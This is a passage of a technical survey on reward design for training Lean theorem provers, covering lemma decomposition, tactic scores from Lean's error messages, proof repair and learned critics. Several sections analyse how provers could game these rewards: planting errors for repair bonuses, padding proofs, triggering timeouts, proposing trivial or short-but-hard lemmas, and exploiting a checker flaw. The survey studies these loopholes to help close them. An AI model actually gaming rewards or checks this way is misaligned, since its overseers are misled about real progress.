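The 37.7% share of new lemmas mentioned earlier overstates how much new mathematics the model found. The program forced the model to propose lemmas for at least half of the theorems in each batch, so the share does not measure how often it would have done so on its own. Some of the lemmas also rephrased known ones. One had the same name and content as a library lemma about the sizes of sets, but put the hypothesis on a separate line. Dong and colleagues say that such copies can still serve as data augmentation, and that the proposed lemmas typically involved no complex ideas.

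### Splitting Lean theorems into training problems

Ren and colleagues used subgoals mainly to produce training data for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 first reasons about a theorem in ordinary language and then writes a Lean sketch, with a `have` line for each planned step and `sorry` for each missing proof. A sketch might look like this:

```lean
theorem product_bound (x y : ℝ) (h : x + y = 2) : x * y ≤ 1 := by
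  have h1 : 0 ≤ (x - y) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h2 : (x + y) ^ 2 = 4 := by sorry
  nlinarith [h1, h2]
```

A program turns each `have` line into two theorems. For `h2`, one keeps only the original hypotheses and the other also includes `h1`. A 7-billion-parameter prover attempts the version that includes the earlier steps. If it proves every subgoal, the program combines the proofs into a full proof of the original theorem.

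Both versions also become practice problems for expert iteration. Proving a subgoal counts as a success on that subgoal alone and adds nothing to the reward for the original theorem. Irrelevant subgoals may waste computation, but the prover cannot gain reward by inventing them, because a different model writes the sketches and is not trained on the results. If one subgoal contains all the difficulty of the original theorem, the prover fails to prove it.

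Ren and colleagues kept only the completed proofs of theorems that the 7B prover could not prove in one go but for which it could prove every subgoal. They combined each proof with DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning, which gave them several hundred examples for the final model's initial training.

The later reinforcement learning used a pass-or-fail reward, but in the early steps of training Ren and colleagues added a consistency reward, which penalises proofs that leave out lemmas the model planned in its chain of thought. They added it because they noticed that the final proofs often departed from the plan. They write that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems with many steps, but give no figure.

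This reward encourages proofs to match their plans, whether or not the plans are good. A model could satisfy it by planning trivial lemmas, or by copying every planned `have` line into a proof that fails. Ren and colleagues do not give a formula, and the effect on hard theorems depends on whether failed proofs also receive the penalty. If they do, an update from a group of failed proofs can favour those that follow their plans most closely. If only accepted proofs receive it, the penalty applies to a correct proof that takes a shortcut and skips a planned lemma. Using the reward only early in training limits both effects, because later training uses only the final reward.

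*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* (2025) studies provers that learn to write the decomposition themselves. It reports that reinforcement learning can train them successfully, and that generating proofs through lemmas gets past plateaus in training. It attributes this to the prover exploring more varied outputs and to the generated lemmas acting as new training data. At 7 billion parameters, this approach outperformed whole-proof generation in sample efficiency and scalability.

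Dividing a long proof into lemmas can make it much easier to find. Suppose a proof needs 20 tactics, and the prover gets each one right with probability 0.8. Eight attempts at the whole proof have an 8.9% chance of producing at least one success. If the same proof divides into four lemmas of five tactics each, eight attempts at each lemma have an 84% chance of proving all four. Both methods generate 160 tactics. The calculation assumes that the prover already has a correct division into lemmas, so finding one becomes the main difficulty.

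### Scoring a decomposition before its lemmas are proved

One way to train for good decompositions is to reward the decomposition itself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Goedel-Code-Prover* for Lean theorems stating that a program meets its specification. Their 8-billion-parameter model receives a score for each decomposition before it has proved any of the lemmas, and the same score later ranks decompositions during proof search. They describe ProD-RL as the closest earlier system.

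A decomposition must pass two checks to score above zero. Lean must accept a proof of the original goal from the proposed lemmas, and this proof must explicitly use all of them. A program then tests each lemma on random inputs and rejects the whole decomposition if it finds a counterexample. Without this test, a model could propose a false lemma, for example that a list is both empty and non-empty, and derive anything from it.

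The score then measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal. Let d be the number of logical and program operators in a statement, such as "and", "for all" or a list operation. For a goal G and lemmas L_1 to L_k that pass both checks, the score is

```
d_all = T · log( exp(d(L_1)/T) + … + exp(d(L_k)/T) )
S     = max( 1 − d_all / d(G), 0 )
```

The quantity d_all is close to the size of the largest lemma and rises slightly with each additional lemma. T controls how much the smaller lemmas count. In an example from Li and colleagues, a goal with 18 operators splits into two lemmas with 7 and 8 operators. The table compares this split with three hypothetical alternatives, using T = 1 and assuming that all pass the checks.

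| Decomposition of a goal with 18 operators | d_all | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two lemmas with 7 and 8 operators | 8.31 | 0.54 |
| The same plus an irrelevant lemma with 3 operators | 8.32 | 0.54 |
| Ten lemmas with 3 operators each | 5.30 | 0.71 |
| One lemma with 4 operators and the whole difficulty | 4 | 0.78 |

An irrelevant lemma can never raise the score, although here it barely lowers it. The formula favours many small lemmas, which is reasonable if each is easier to prove. The last row shows the problem with counting only operators, since a short statement can be extremely hard to prove, as Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Random testing does not help when the lemma is true, or when it is false but counterexamples are rare. Li and colleagues list the purely syntactic count as a limitation of their method.

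In the experiments, the score still distinguished well between tasks the system proved and tasks it did not. Its AUROC was 0.903 on Verina, a set of 189 verification tasks, which means that a randomly chosen proved task had a better score than a randomly chosen unproved one about 90% of the time. More training on the score could in principle weaken this link, because the model might learn to write short but hard lemmas.

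Li and colleagues use the score only to train decomposition, with GRPO, and teach proof writing by supervised learning on successful proofs. They keep the two separate because, they write, simply combining the score with the pass-or-fail reward for proving lemmas makes the decomposition updates dominate, and the model stops improving at writing proofs. The table shows the share of Verina tasks solved before and after this training stage.

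| Independent runs per task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.1% |
| 10 | 44.9% | 46.0% |
| 20 | 53.9% | 57.1% |
| 32 | 66.1% | 68.8% |

The gains are two to six tasks from a single training run, and Li and colleagues say that they do not establish statistical significance. When the model failed to prove a lemma during this stage, a stronger outside model could supply the proof for the supervised part. The improvement may therefore come partly from learning from more proofs, not only from rewarding decompositions.

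### Decomposition with no subgoal reward

The larger gains come from decomposition itself. On Verina, Gemini-3-Flash solved 19.6% of the tasks when it wrote whole proofs, 54.4% when it proved lemmas from GPT-5.2-Pro's decompositions, and 58.2% when the decompositions came from the model that Li and colleagues had trained. Their search also raised the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, which they did not train, from 20.1% to 44.9%. These comparisons did not use equal amounts of computation, so part of the difference comes from more attempts and repairs.

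Tan found a similar effect with a fixed model in Lean. On a small pilot set of verified-programming tasks, repeatedly repairing whole attempts solved 46.2%, while a system that also divided the tasks into subgoals and revised the resulting proofs solved 69.2%. Yao reports that several recent provers, including Hilbert, Mechanic and Aristotle, also split goals with `sorry` placeholders.

A designer can therefore let the prover decompose theorems and use the proved lemmas as practice problems, but still reward it for the original theorem only when the proof is complete. None of the three exploits then earns a reward, as long as the prover is not also rewarded for the number of lemmas it supplies. However, this reward does not distinguish better incomplete decompositions from worse ones. Tan ran into this difficulty on a benchmark drawn from a real cryptography library, where results remained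 weak, and lists better evaluation of progress among the things still missing.

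## Grading failed proofs by the checker's error messages

When Lean rejects a proof, it reports where the proof failed and why. A designer can turn these reports into scores for failed proofs without training a critic or having the prover propose lemmas. Computing the scores adds almost no work, since Lean has to check the proof anyway.

### What Lean reports about a failed proof

The reason Lean gives may be a fact of the wrong type, a name that it cannot find or a goal that the tactic could not close. Here is a failed version of the `swap_and` proof:

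```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.1
  · exact h.1
```

Lean reports a type mismatch at the first `exact h.1`, because the goal there is `q` and `h.1` proves `p`. The last line is correct.

A tactic can lack an error message without being a correct step. After a tactic fails, Lean normally skips the tactics that follow it in the same block, so they produce no errors. According to Lean's language reference, `try` succeeds even if the tactic inside it fails. `sorry` produces only a warning. If a script ends with goals still open, every tactic in it may have succeeded. The resulting error comes from a check that Lean makes once no tactics are left, as Jovan Gerbscheid explains in an April 2025 discussion on the Lean community's forum.

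Counting errors is no more reliable. Lean's documentation describes an error-recovery mode in which some tactics fill unfinished cases with a placeholder so that checking can continue. Two scripts that are equally far from a proof can therefore produce different numbers of error messages.

A tactic that succeeded is legal in the state where it ran, but it may still be useless, like the small sums in the earlier `hard` example, or lead to a state from which the prover will never finish the proof.

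### Rewarding tactics one at a time

Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025), in *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, tested how much a prover gains from learning to write legal tactics. They started from ReProver, which searches tactic by tactic and looks up relevant lemmas in Lean's library. At each proof state in a collection of human proofs, the model proposed eight tactics and Lean ran each one. The reward looks only one step ahead. An invalid tactic gets 0, and a valid one gets

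```
r = 2 · ln( 1 + e^((g_before − g_after) / 2) )
```

where g_before and g_after are the numbers of open goals before and after the tactic.

| Effect of the tactic | Reward |
|---|---|
| Closes one goal | 1.95 |
| Leaves the number of goals unchanged | 1.39 |
| Splits one goal into two | 0.95 |
| Produces an error | 0 |

A legal tactic that achieves nothing therefore earns more than `constructor` does in `swap_and`, although splitting the goal is a good first move there. The effect on training depends on the other tactics in the group. `constructor` gets an advantage of 2.65 if the other seven all produce errors, but −2.65 if they are all legal and leave the number of goals unchanged. As the model learns to avoid errors, the reward can therefore start to discourage splitting. However, the model cannot collect reward by repeatedly creating and closing goals, because training scores each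 tactic separately and starts from states in human proofs.

Rajaee and colleagues also trained versions with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely. Each pair consisted of a valid and an invalid tactic for the same state. The table shows LeanListener, their GRPO version, and the DPO version with the most valid tactics.

| Training | Valid tactics among the top eight | States with no valid tactic | Theorems proved |
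|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReProver) | 40.77% | 12.74% | 52.76% |
| DPO on validity | 44.75% | 11.88% | 50.85% |
| GRPO on goal counts | 51.01% | 7.44% | 53.21% |

With DPO, the model wrote more valid tactics but proved fewer theorems. Rajaee and colleagues suspect that tactic length happened to correlate with validity in the preference pairs, and that the model therefore learned to write longer tactics that were not necessarily useful. With GRPO, the share of valid tactics rose by ten points, while the share of theorems proved rose by less than half a point, with no error bars. The model also found its proofs in up to 20% less time. Rajaee and colleagues did not run GRPO on validity alone, so it is unclear how much the goal counts contributed. They also found that LeanListener lost more proofs when a theorem needed more than one step, and they suggest looking further ahead.

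### Combining tactic scores with the verdict

Kim and Yun train models that write whole proofs. They keep the final reward and add a score for each tactic.

1. Lean checks the proof, and a program splits the script into tactics in the order in which they appear.
2. If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic scores 1. If not, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1.
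3. The program subtracts the group's success rate from each score.
4. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the first token of the tactic. All other tokens keep the ordinary advantage.

First-error propagation extends the error score to all later tactics. Kim and Yun argue that a model writes each tactic as a continuation of everything before it, so whatever follows an error builds on an invalid start. The rule also keeps tactics Lean never executed from counting as correct. However, it penalises correct work in separate branches. In the failed `swap_and` proof, the last line gets −0.1 even though it proves its own goal and does not depend on the line that failed.

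Kim and Yun place the credit on the first token because it is usually the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `have`, which determines what the rest of the tactic can do. Subtracting the success rate makes the penalty for a failed proof larger on easy theorems than on hard ones. It also gives tactics no extra credit when all the proofs in a group succeed.

The table gives the total advantage at the first token of a tactic for groups of four, the size used in the experiments.

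| Position of the tactic | One proof accepted | No proof accepted |
|---|---|---|
| In an accepted proof | 2.48 | – |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| In a failed proof, from the first error on | −0.93 | −0.10 |

In a group with one success, the position of the error changes the advantage by only 0.05. The tactic scores mostly apply the pass-or-fail result a second time, concentrated on the tokens that choose a tactic.

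A group of failed proofs now produces an update, whereas it produces none under plain GRPO. The update is small because the method does not divide the tactic scores by their standard deviation. Every score in such a group is also negative, so training makes all the chosen tactics less likely, especially the faulty ones, without showing the model what to write instead.

### What the tactic scores gained

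The main experiments used STP-Lean, the 7-billion-parameter prover from the STP project, and 10,000 training samples. A run took just under a day on four GPUs. The table gives the share of test theorems proved, with standard deviations. The standard deviations apparently come from repeated sampling of one trained model, so they do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

| Version | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 64 attempts | ProofNet, 32 attempts | ProofNet, 64 attempts |
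|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.9 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 17.2 ± 0 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
| Final reward only | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Full method | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Same penalty (−0.1) for all tactics in failed proofs | 57.7 ± 0.2 | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.6 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
| Penalty of −0.5 from the first error on | 57.0 ± 0.4 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 17.6 ± 0.3 | 18.6 ± 0.8 |
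| No first-error propagation | 56.4 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 17.4 ± 0.3 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |
| No baseline | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 17.9 ± 0.3 | 18.3 ± 0.5 |
| Credit on all tokens of a tactic | 56.3 ± 0.6 | 57.8 ± 0.7 | 18.1 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
| Credit on the last token | 56.7 ± 0.9 | 57.5 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0 | 17.7 ± 0.5 |
| Credit on the first token and the 10% most uncertain ones | 56.4 ± 0.2 | 57.1 ± 0.5 | 17.9 ± 0.8 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |
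| Each tactic also credited with later scores | 55.3 ± 0.4 | 57.5 ± 0.2 | 18.1 ± 0.3 | 18.6 ± 0.3 |

On miniF2F with 64 attempts, the full method beat the final reward alone by 1.3 points, or about three theorems out of 244. On ProofNet, it was ahead with 32 attempts and tied with 64, where neither method improved on the untrained model. Results were similar for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which Kim and Yun first trained on proofs from STP. With 64 attempts, the full method scored 57.8% on miniF2F, compared with 57.4% for the final reward alone, and 18.5% on ProofNet, compared with 17.6%.

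The version with the same penalty throughout is the most informative because it ignores where the error is. It still beats the final reward alone on miniF2F, by 2.0 points with 32 attempts and 0.8 with 64, so much of the gain there may come from the extra weight on each tactic's first token rather than from Lean's error messages. On ProofNet, the full method scores about a point higher than this version at both budgets. This is some evidence that the position of the error helps, though one point on ProofNet is only about two theorems.

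The tactic scores do not work well alone. STP-Lean trained without the ordinary GRPO advantage reached 56.8% on miniF2F and 17.9% on ProofNet with 64 attempts. Kim and Yun report that this version improved quickly at first and then stalled.

Most of the other changes lowered the scores by one or two points, often within the standard deviations. All the comparisons use the benchmarks' test sets. If Kim and Yun also chose their final settings by these scores, part of the full method's lead is luck. They used a release candidate of Lean 4.9.0, which has the flaw behind the DeepSeek-Prover-V2 incident, and report no axiom audit. The gains are only a few theorems, so even one or two incomplete proofs would matter.

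Kim and Yun also varied the time limit for checking a proof. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs exceeded it and too few attempts produced a useful reward. Limits of 10, 15 and 30 seconds all did much better, with 15 the best overall. They suggest that 10 or 15 seconds sometimes beat 30 because the shorter limit steered the model toward shorter proofs, but they did not test this explanation separately.

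### What a model could gain from the tactic scores

Padding a failed proof does not pay, because no tactic in it can score above zero. Padding an accepted proof looks more attractive, since every tactic in it scores 1. But the model does not know in advance which proofs Lean will accept. Suppose it adds a needless legal tactic that does not change its success rate p. The tactic's average score, after subtracting the baseline, is

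```
p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−0.05) − p = −0.05 · (1 − p)
```

This is slightly negative, so training discourages the padding a little. The model's average output length stayed stable during training, which fits this calculation. STP-Lean did pad some proofs before this training. In one published example, it ended a failed proof with nine copies of `<;> assumption`.

The scores create a different problem on theorems the model can hardly ever prove. A legal but useless tactic scores −0.05, and a bold one that fails scores −0.1. Suppose the bold tactic completes the proof with probability s. Counting only the tactic scores, it does better on average if

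```
s − 0.1 · (1 − s) > −0.05
```

which requires s to be above 4.5%. The final reward lowers this threshold, but only in groups where some proof succeeds. On the hardest theorems, the tactic scores therefore favour caution.

Kim and Yun give an example of useless steps from their own results. An Olympiad problem asks for all integer functions that satisfy f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that cannot handle an unknown function. Lean reported the first error at `omega`, but the first error in a script may come long after the plan went wrong. Kim and Yun write that their method does not penalise the earlier tactics. Their formula gives those tactics −0.05, the milder penalty, and would give the same score to a substitution that led toward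 a proof if the attempt failed.

Timed-out attempts create another loophole. Kim and Yun treat them as failures but set all their tactic scores to 0, which is better than −0.05 or −0.1. In a group where every attempt fails, training doesn't adjust the tactics in timed-out proofs but makes those in the other proofs less likely. A model could avoid penalties on hard theorems by starting a computation that runs past 15 seconds. The header in the training prompts makes this easier by switching off Lean's own limit on computation. Kim and Yun do not report that their models did this, and the difference in score is small. Giving timed-out attempts the full error penalty would close the loophole, but it would also penalize correct proofs that run slowly on a busy machine.

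### Why the shaping argument gives no guarantee

Kim and Yun relate their scores to potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged. They note that for any single attempt, there are potentials whose step-by-step changes equal the tactic scores. Working backwards from a potential of 0 at the end of the attempt gives these potentials.

This construction works for any list of numbers, so it doesn't show whether the scores are safe. The starting potential is −3 for the accepted `swap_and` proof, whose three tactics each score 1, and +0.25 for the failed version, whose tactics score −0.05, −0.1 and −0.1. Both attempts start in the same state, but the classical result requires one fixed potential for each state. Kim and Yun partly concede this, since they construct the potential for a fixed attempt and call the argument a conceptual framework.

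Their account of an ideal potential has another weakness. They define the chance of success as the chance that no later tactic produces an error, so it can only rise as long as the tactics are legal. But as the Olympiad example shows, a proof can become less likely to succeed with every legal step.

### Training a prover to repair its proofs

A designer can show error messages to the prover and let it try again, instead of converting them into scores. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained two existing 7B provers this way. The model reasons in ordinary language and writes a proof. Lean checks the proof, and the training program adds the result to the model's text. If the proof fails, the model reads the errors and writes a new version.

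The models first learned the format from about 7,000 examples. For some of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected failed proofs using Lean's error messages, and the team kept the corrections that Lean accepted. The team then trained the models with reinforcement learning, using one revision per attempt. They excluded the tokens of Lean's messages from the update calculation because the model did not write them.

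Ji and colleagues base the reward mainly on whether the proof compiles, with a smaller reward of 0.2 for following the format. Their training algorithm, a GRPO variant called DAPO, leaves out groups in which all proofs succeed or all fail, so normalisation does not magnify the format reward in a group of failures. They also tried more detailed rewards for accepted proofs, without clear benefit.

The table gives scores on miniF2F with 32 attempts per theorem. Ordinary reinforcement learning used the same reward and algorithm but no feedback from Lean within an attempt.

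| Starting model | No further training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training with feedback, first draft | Training with feedback, after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover 7B | 63.1% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 75.4% | 76.6% |

The first drafts were no better than those from ordinary reinforcement learning, so the advantage comes from the revision. Revisions also use more computation, up to 64 checked proofs per theorem instead of 32. The extra computation does not seem to explain the whole gain, since the untrained models scored only 67.2% and 76.2% with 128 attempts. Although training had included only one revision, further revisions raised the Kimina model's score to 69.2% but did not help the DeepSeek model.

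On ProofNet with 128 attempts, the Kimina model improved from 11.8% to 18.2%, while the DeepSeek model stayed about level. Ji and colleagues suggest that a strong prover gains less from their method because few training problems are hard enough for it yet sometimes solvable. They tested under Lean 4.9.0, which has a flaw the DeepSeek model had learned to exploit, and report no axiom audit, so that model's one-point gain on miniF2F is especially uncertain.

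### Why paying for each fixed error backfires

A designer might want to reward the repairs themselves, so that a failed attempt earns something if its second draft has fewer errors. Let R be the final reward, E₁ and E₂ the numbers of errors in the two drafts, and b the payment for each error fixed:

```
total = R + b · (E₁ − E₂)
```

A model that proves `swap_and` correctly in its first draft earns 1. If it deliberately uses the wrong half of the hypothesis in both branches and then corrects them, it earns 1 + 2b. It can also earn the bonus on a theorem it cannot prove, by adding true but irrelevant lemmas with faulty proofs and then fixing them. With b = 0.1, fixing ten such lemmas earns as much as a full proof. None of the studies above used such a reward, so this exploit is inferred from the formula rather than observed.

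Subtracting b for each error in the first draft removes the incentive to add errors deliberately, but the total reward becomes R − b·E₂, which penalizes the errors that remain. A model can avoid this penalty by replacing every hard step with `sorry`. If the program also adds b·E₂ back when the attempt ends, the error terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and only R remains.

Paying only for the final proof gives no reason to plant errors. Suppose a model's first draft succeeds 30% of the time, and it repairs 20% of its genuine failures. Its overall success rate is

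```
0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44
```

If the model plants an error in its first draft, its second draft becomes its first real attempt, and its success rate falls to 0.30. Planting errors also lowers the success rate when more revisions are allowed, because each planted error uses one up. The reward has to count a correct first draft as a full success, because rewarding only proofs that succeed after a revision would again give the model an incentive to plant errors.

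A reward for the final proof also gives the model no incentive to succeed on the first draft, except that a repair might fail. To encourage good first drafts, a designer can reward later successes slightly less. If success after a revision still receives at least 0.9 of the full reward, the policy with the highest reward has a success rate at least 90% as high as the best achievable.

### Learning from errors that the prover did not make

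A model also cannot gain by planting errors if the broken proofs come from somewhere else. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made 260,125 broken proofs from 39,492 correct ones. A program made some by replacing a lemma with a related one or a tactic with a similar one, and a language model made others by rewriting one or more lines. The team kept only the versions that failed to compile, and trained models to reproduce the correct proof from the broken one and Lean's error message.

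This is supervised learning, with no reward. It raised the success rate of a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters from 1.1% to 27.4% on 1,835 unseen broken proofs, with one try each. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B scored 26.8% without this training. Success rates varied widely by type of error. The table shows the 8B version of Goedel-Prover-V2 before and after training.

| Error in the proof | Before | After |
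|---|---|---|
| Lemma replaced by a program | 12.7% | 36.8% |
| Tactic replaced by a program | 19.6% | 41.7% |
| One line rewritten by a language model | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Several lines rewritten by a language model | 19.4% | 20.8% |

The model became much better at correcting errors inserted by a program but barely improved on those written by a language model, which are probably closer to a prover's own mistakes. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to reverse the program's substitutions. In a separate trial, Wang and colleagues asked Goedel-Prover to correct failed proofs, and it typically wrote new ones from scratch. Rewarding the final proof would treat this as a success, which is fine if the aim is to prove theorems but does not teach the model to repair proofs.

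*Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) added the 4B repair model to a search with ReProver, without training either model further. When Lean rejects a tactic, the repair model receives the tactic, the proof state and the error message, and generates a replacement. The table covers 1,990 theorems.

| Tactics sampled per state | Theorems proved without repair | Average time | Theorems proved with one repair per failed tactic | Average time |
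|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 30 s | 9.0% | 30 s |
| 3 | 20.9% | 55 s | 23.8% | 84 s |
| 5 | 29.9% | 116 s | 33.5% | 192 s |
| 8 | 34.8% | 201 s | 38.7% | 367 s |

Repair helps at every sample size, and the first repair provides 84% to 96% of the total gain. But at similar running times, sampling more tactics can work better. With eight tactics and no repair, the search proves 34.8% of the theorems at 201 seconds per theorem, compared with 33.5% at 192 seconds with five tactics and repair. Repair is clearly worthwhile only when the search samples a single tactic per state. Deng and colleagues found that almost all the gain came from repairing shallow failures in running a tactic, and very little from repairing structural errors such as type mismatches.

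## Using a learned critic to reward progress

Lean's error messages locate the tactic that broke a script, but they don't show whether the earlier steps were leading to a proof. A critic estimates this by scoring a proof state or a failed proof. A designer can use the score to choose where to search next, or add it to the training reward. Most published critics for formal proofs only guide search, so most of the evidence comes from search.

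### What a critic learns to predict

In the table, V is the critic's output and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

| Prediction | Label | Loss for one example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a search from the state succeeds | y, from 0 for failure to 1 for success | −y·log V − (1 − y)·log(1 − V), or (V − y)² |
| How many steps remain | n, counted in a known proof | (V − n)² |
| Which of two states is better | A preferred state and a worse one | −log σ(V_preferred − V_worse) |

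The last loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. A critic trained this way can rank states, but its scores are not probabilities of success. A designer who uses them in a reward has to choose a scale.

All three kinds of label (successes, step counts and preferred states) normally come from theorems that already have proofs. When a theorem has no known proof, a failed search may mean that the state cannot lead to one, or only that the search ran out of time. A critic's labels are therefore least reliable on the theorems where designers most want to give partial credit.

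### Learning from the outcome of a search

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux et al., 2022) trains one network both to propose tactics and to act as critic. The network estimates a goal's value by comparing the probabilities of two special tokens, one for "provable" and one for "unprovable". The combined value of several open goals is the product of their individual values, as in QEDCartographer.

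After each search, goals the system has proved get the label 1. A goal gets 0 if Lean or another proof assistant rejected every sampled tactic, or if every tactic led to such a dead end. A goal that is still undecided after enough visits gets the average value the search computed for its best tactic.

The team compared these graded labels with stricter ones that give every unproved goal a 0, and with a search that has no critic. The tests used Metamath, a proof assistant whose only rule is substitution, and Equations, an environment the team built for proving mathematical identities.

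| Critic | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded labels | 68.6% | 57.4% | 78.1% |
| 0 for every unproved goal | 67.6% | 57.4% | 63.1% |
| None | 64.8% | 52.2% | 65.6% |

On Equations, the strict critic did worse than no critic. Lample and colleagues explain that labeling every undecided goal 0 is too pessimistic. But their graded labels use an undecided goal's average value, which comes largely from the critic's own earlier estimates, so an overrated goal can keep its high label until the search proves or rules out something below it.

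In Lean, the full system proved 41.0% of the miniF2F test theorems with 64 attempts per theorem, compared with 36.6% for the prover of Polu and colleagues. This comparison covers the whole method, so it does not isolate the critic's effect.

### Learning from preferences between states

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, used a critic because their ordinary search, which favours tactics to which the prover assigns high probability, seldom found long proofs. They trained the critic, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of pairs of proof states. In the first, both states lie on the same successful proof, and the critic should score the later one higher. In the second, both states come from the same parent, and the critic should give a higher score to the one that led to a proof. The second kind can be mislabelled, since the other state may also have a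 proof that the search never found.

The final training set had 454,000 pairs. On 6,510 pairs from the miniF2F test theorems, the critic chose the right state 78.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

With 256 passes per theorem, ordinary search proved 59.4% of the miniF2F test theorems, and a mixed search in which the critic guided half the passes proved 65.9%. With only 64 passes, the mixed search proved 63.8%, still more than ordinary search did with 256. Some of the gain may come from mixing two search methods rather than from the critic itself. The team reports no miniF2F score for critic-guided search alone, so the two effects can't be separated. During expert iteration, proofs found with the critic averaged 4.44 steps, compared with 1.66 without it.

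Wu, Huang and colleagues say they lack a stable way to measure a critic's quality, which makes it hard to improve the critic. Accuracy on pairs is easy to compute, but it weights all mistakes equally, even though one mistake near the start of a proof can misdirect a whole search.

### Counting the remaining steps

*LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict how many tactics a proof still needs. The labels come from the shortest proof that a ReProver search found for each theorem. These proofs averaged only 2.47 steps, so the team kept all the data from proofs longer than 20 steps but only 1% from proofs of up to five, which raised the average to 10.1.

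Given the proof state and the tactics so far, the model predicted the exact number of remaining steps for 75.8% of test states, with an average error of 3.15 steps. Without the earlier tactics, accuracy fell to 62.5% and the average error rose to 5.08 steps. Even with the earlier tactics, the wrong predictions, about a quarter of the total, were off by roughly 13 steps on average.

The search then ranks states by a weighted sum of this prediction and the prover's own log-probabilities.

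| Weight on predicted steps | Mathlib test theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% |
| 0.2 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% |
| 1 | 18.5% |

The predictions raise the score by almost four points when they have a minor influence on the search, but cut it by more than half when they alone guide it. This is probably because the model was trained only on states from successful proofs. Its training data included no dead ends, for which the number of remaining steps is meaningless, but the model still predicts a number for them. Rewarding a prover for low predicted counts would therefore encourage it to reach dead ends that the model mistakes for nearly finished proofs.

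In *HunyuanProver*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) made the counting task easier by having the critic narrow down the number in stages. To express 6 on a scale of 1 to 8, it first chooses the upper half, then the third quarter, then the exact number. Nearby numbers often share their first choices, so a small error matters less. Using this critic in place of the prover's own confidence raised the miniF2F score from 64.75% to 68.44%, a gain of nine theorems. The team also trained a critic on search outcomes, labelling states +1 or −1, but tested it only with a different search algorithm, so its separate effect is unclear.

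### Critics that explain their scores

A generative reward model is a language model that writes its assessment as text, usually with a critique before the score. The critique can help a person see why a step scored badly, but scores written as whole numbers are coarse.

Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, get finer scores from a model of this kind for Lean, called Leibniz. It has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads a proof state with a proposed step in ordinary language, writes a critique, and rates the step from 1 to 5 for logic, for fit with the proof state and for clarity. The program doesn't use the written digit as the reward. It takes the probabilities that the model gave to the five possible digits and averages them:

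```
score = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + 3·P(3) + 4·P(4) + 5·P(5)
```

If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.4 and 4 a probability of 0.6, the score is the probability-weighted average, 3.6. The training loss is the ordinary loss for reproducing the annotators' critique and digits, plus half the mean squared error between these averages and the annotators' fractional scores.

The model trained on about 1,800 examples. The table shows how often each model ranked a correct proposal above a flawed one for the same proof state, on a separate test set of 400 examples.

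| Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o, no further training | 72.4% |
| Generative model trained on written digits only | 78.5% |
| Model that outputs a number and no text | 81.2% |
| Leibniz | 84.6% |

Leibniz ranks better than the number-only model, but its errors in matching the annotators' exact scores were slightly larger on logic and fit. Random sampling sometimes changed the critique and, with it, the scores that followed, so the team always uses the most probable text.

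Separating fit from logic is useful when a proposal may be sound mathematics but doesn't help prove the goal. In one test case, the proposal invokes the Pythagorean theorem when the goal is to show that n × n is positive for a positive natural number n. Clarity is riskier as a reward, since a prover could raise that rating by explaining a bad step well. Ji, Tan and colleagues did not test the model in a proof search, and they leave training a prover with it to future work.

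### The difference between guiding a search and setting a reward

If a critic overrates a state, the search wastes computation on it, but the kernel still rejects anything that is not a proof. Underrating a state can do more harm because the search may miss a proof. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a Lean search that drops any new state its critic judges infeasible, so a wrong judgement removes that branch. Li, Du and colleagues warn that best-first search inherits the critic's biases because it follows only the critic's scores. In both searches, a prover trained only on accepted proofs gains nothing by reaching a state that the critic overrates.

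Once the critic's score is part of the reward, the prover learns from the critic's errors too. Training makes the prover reach overrated states more often, which gives it more chances to find others like them. The kernel can't prevent this, because the score rewards attempts that the kernel has already rejected.

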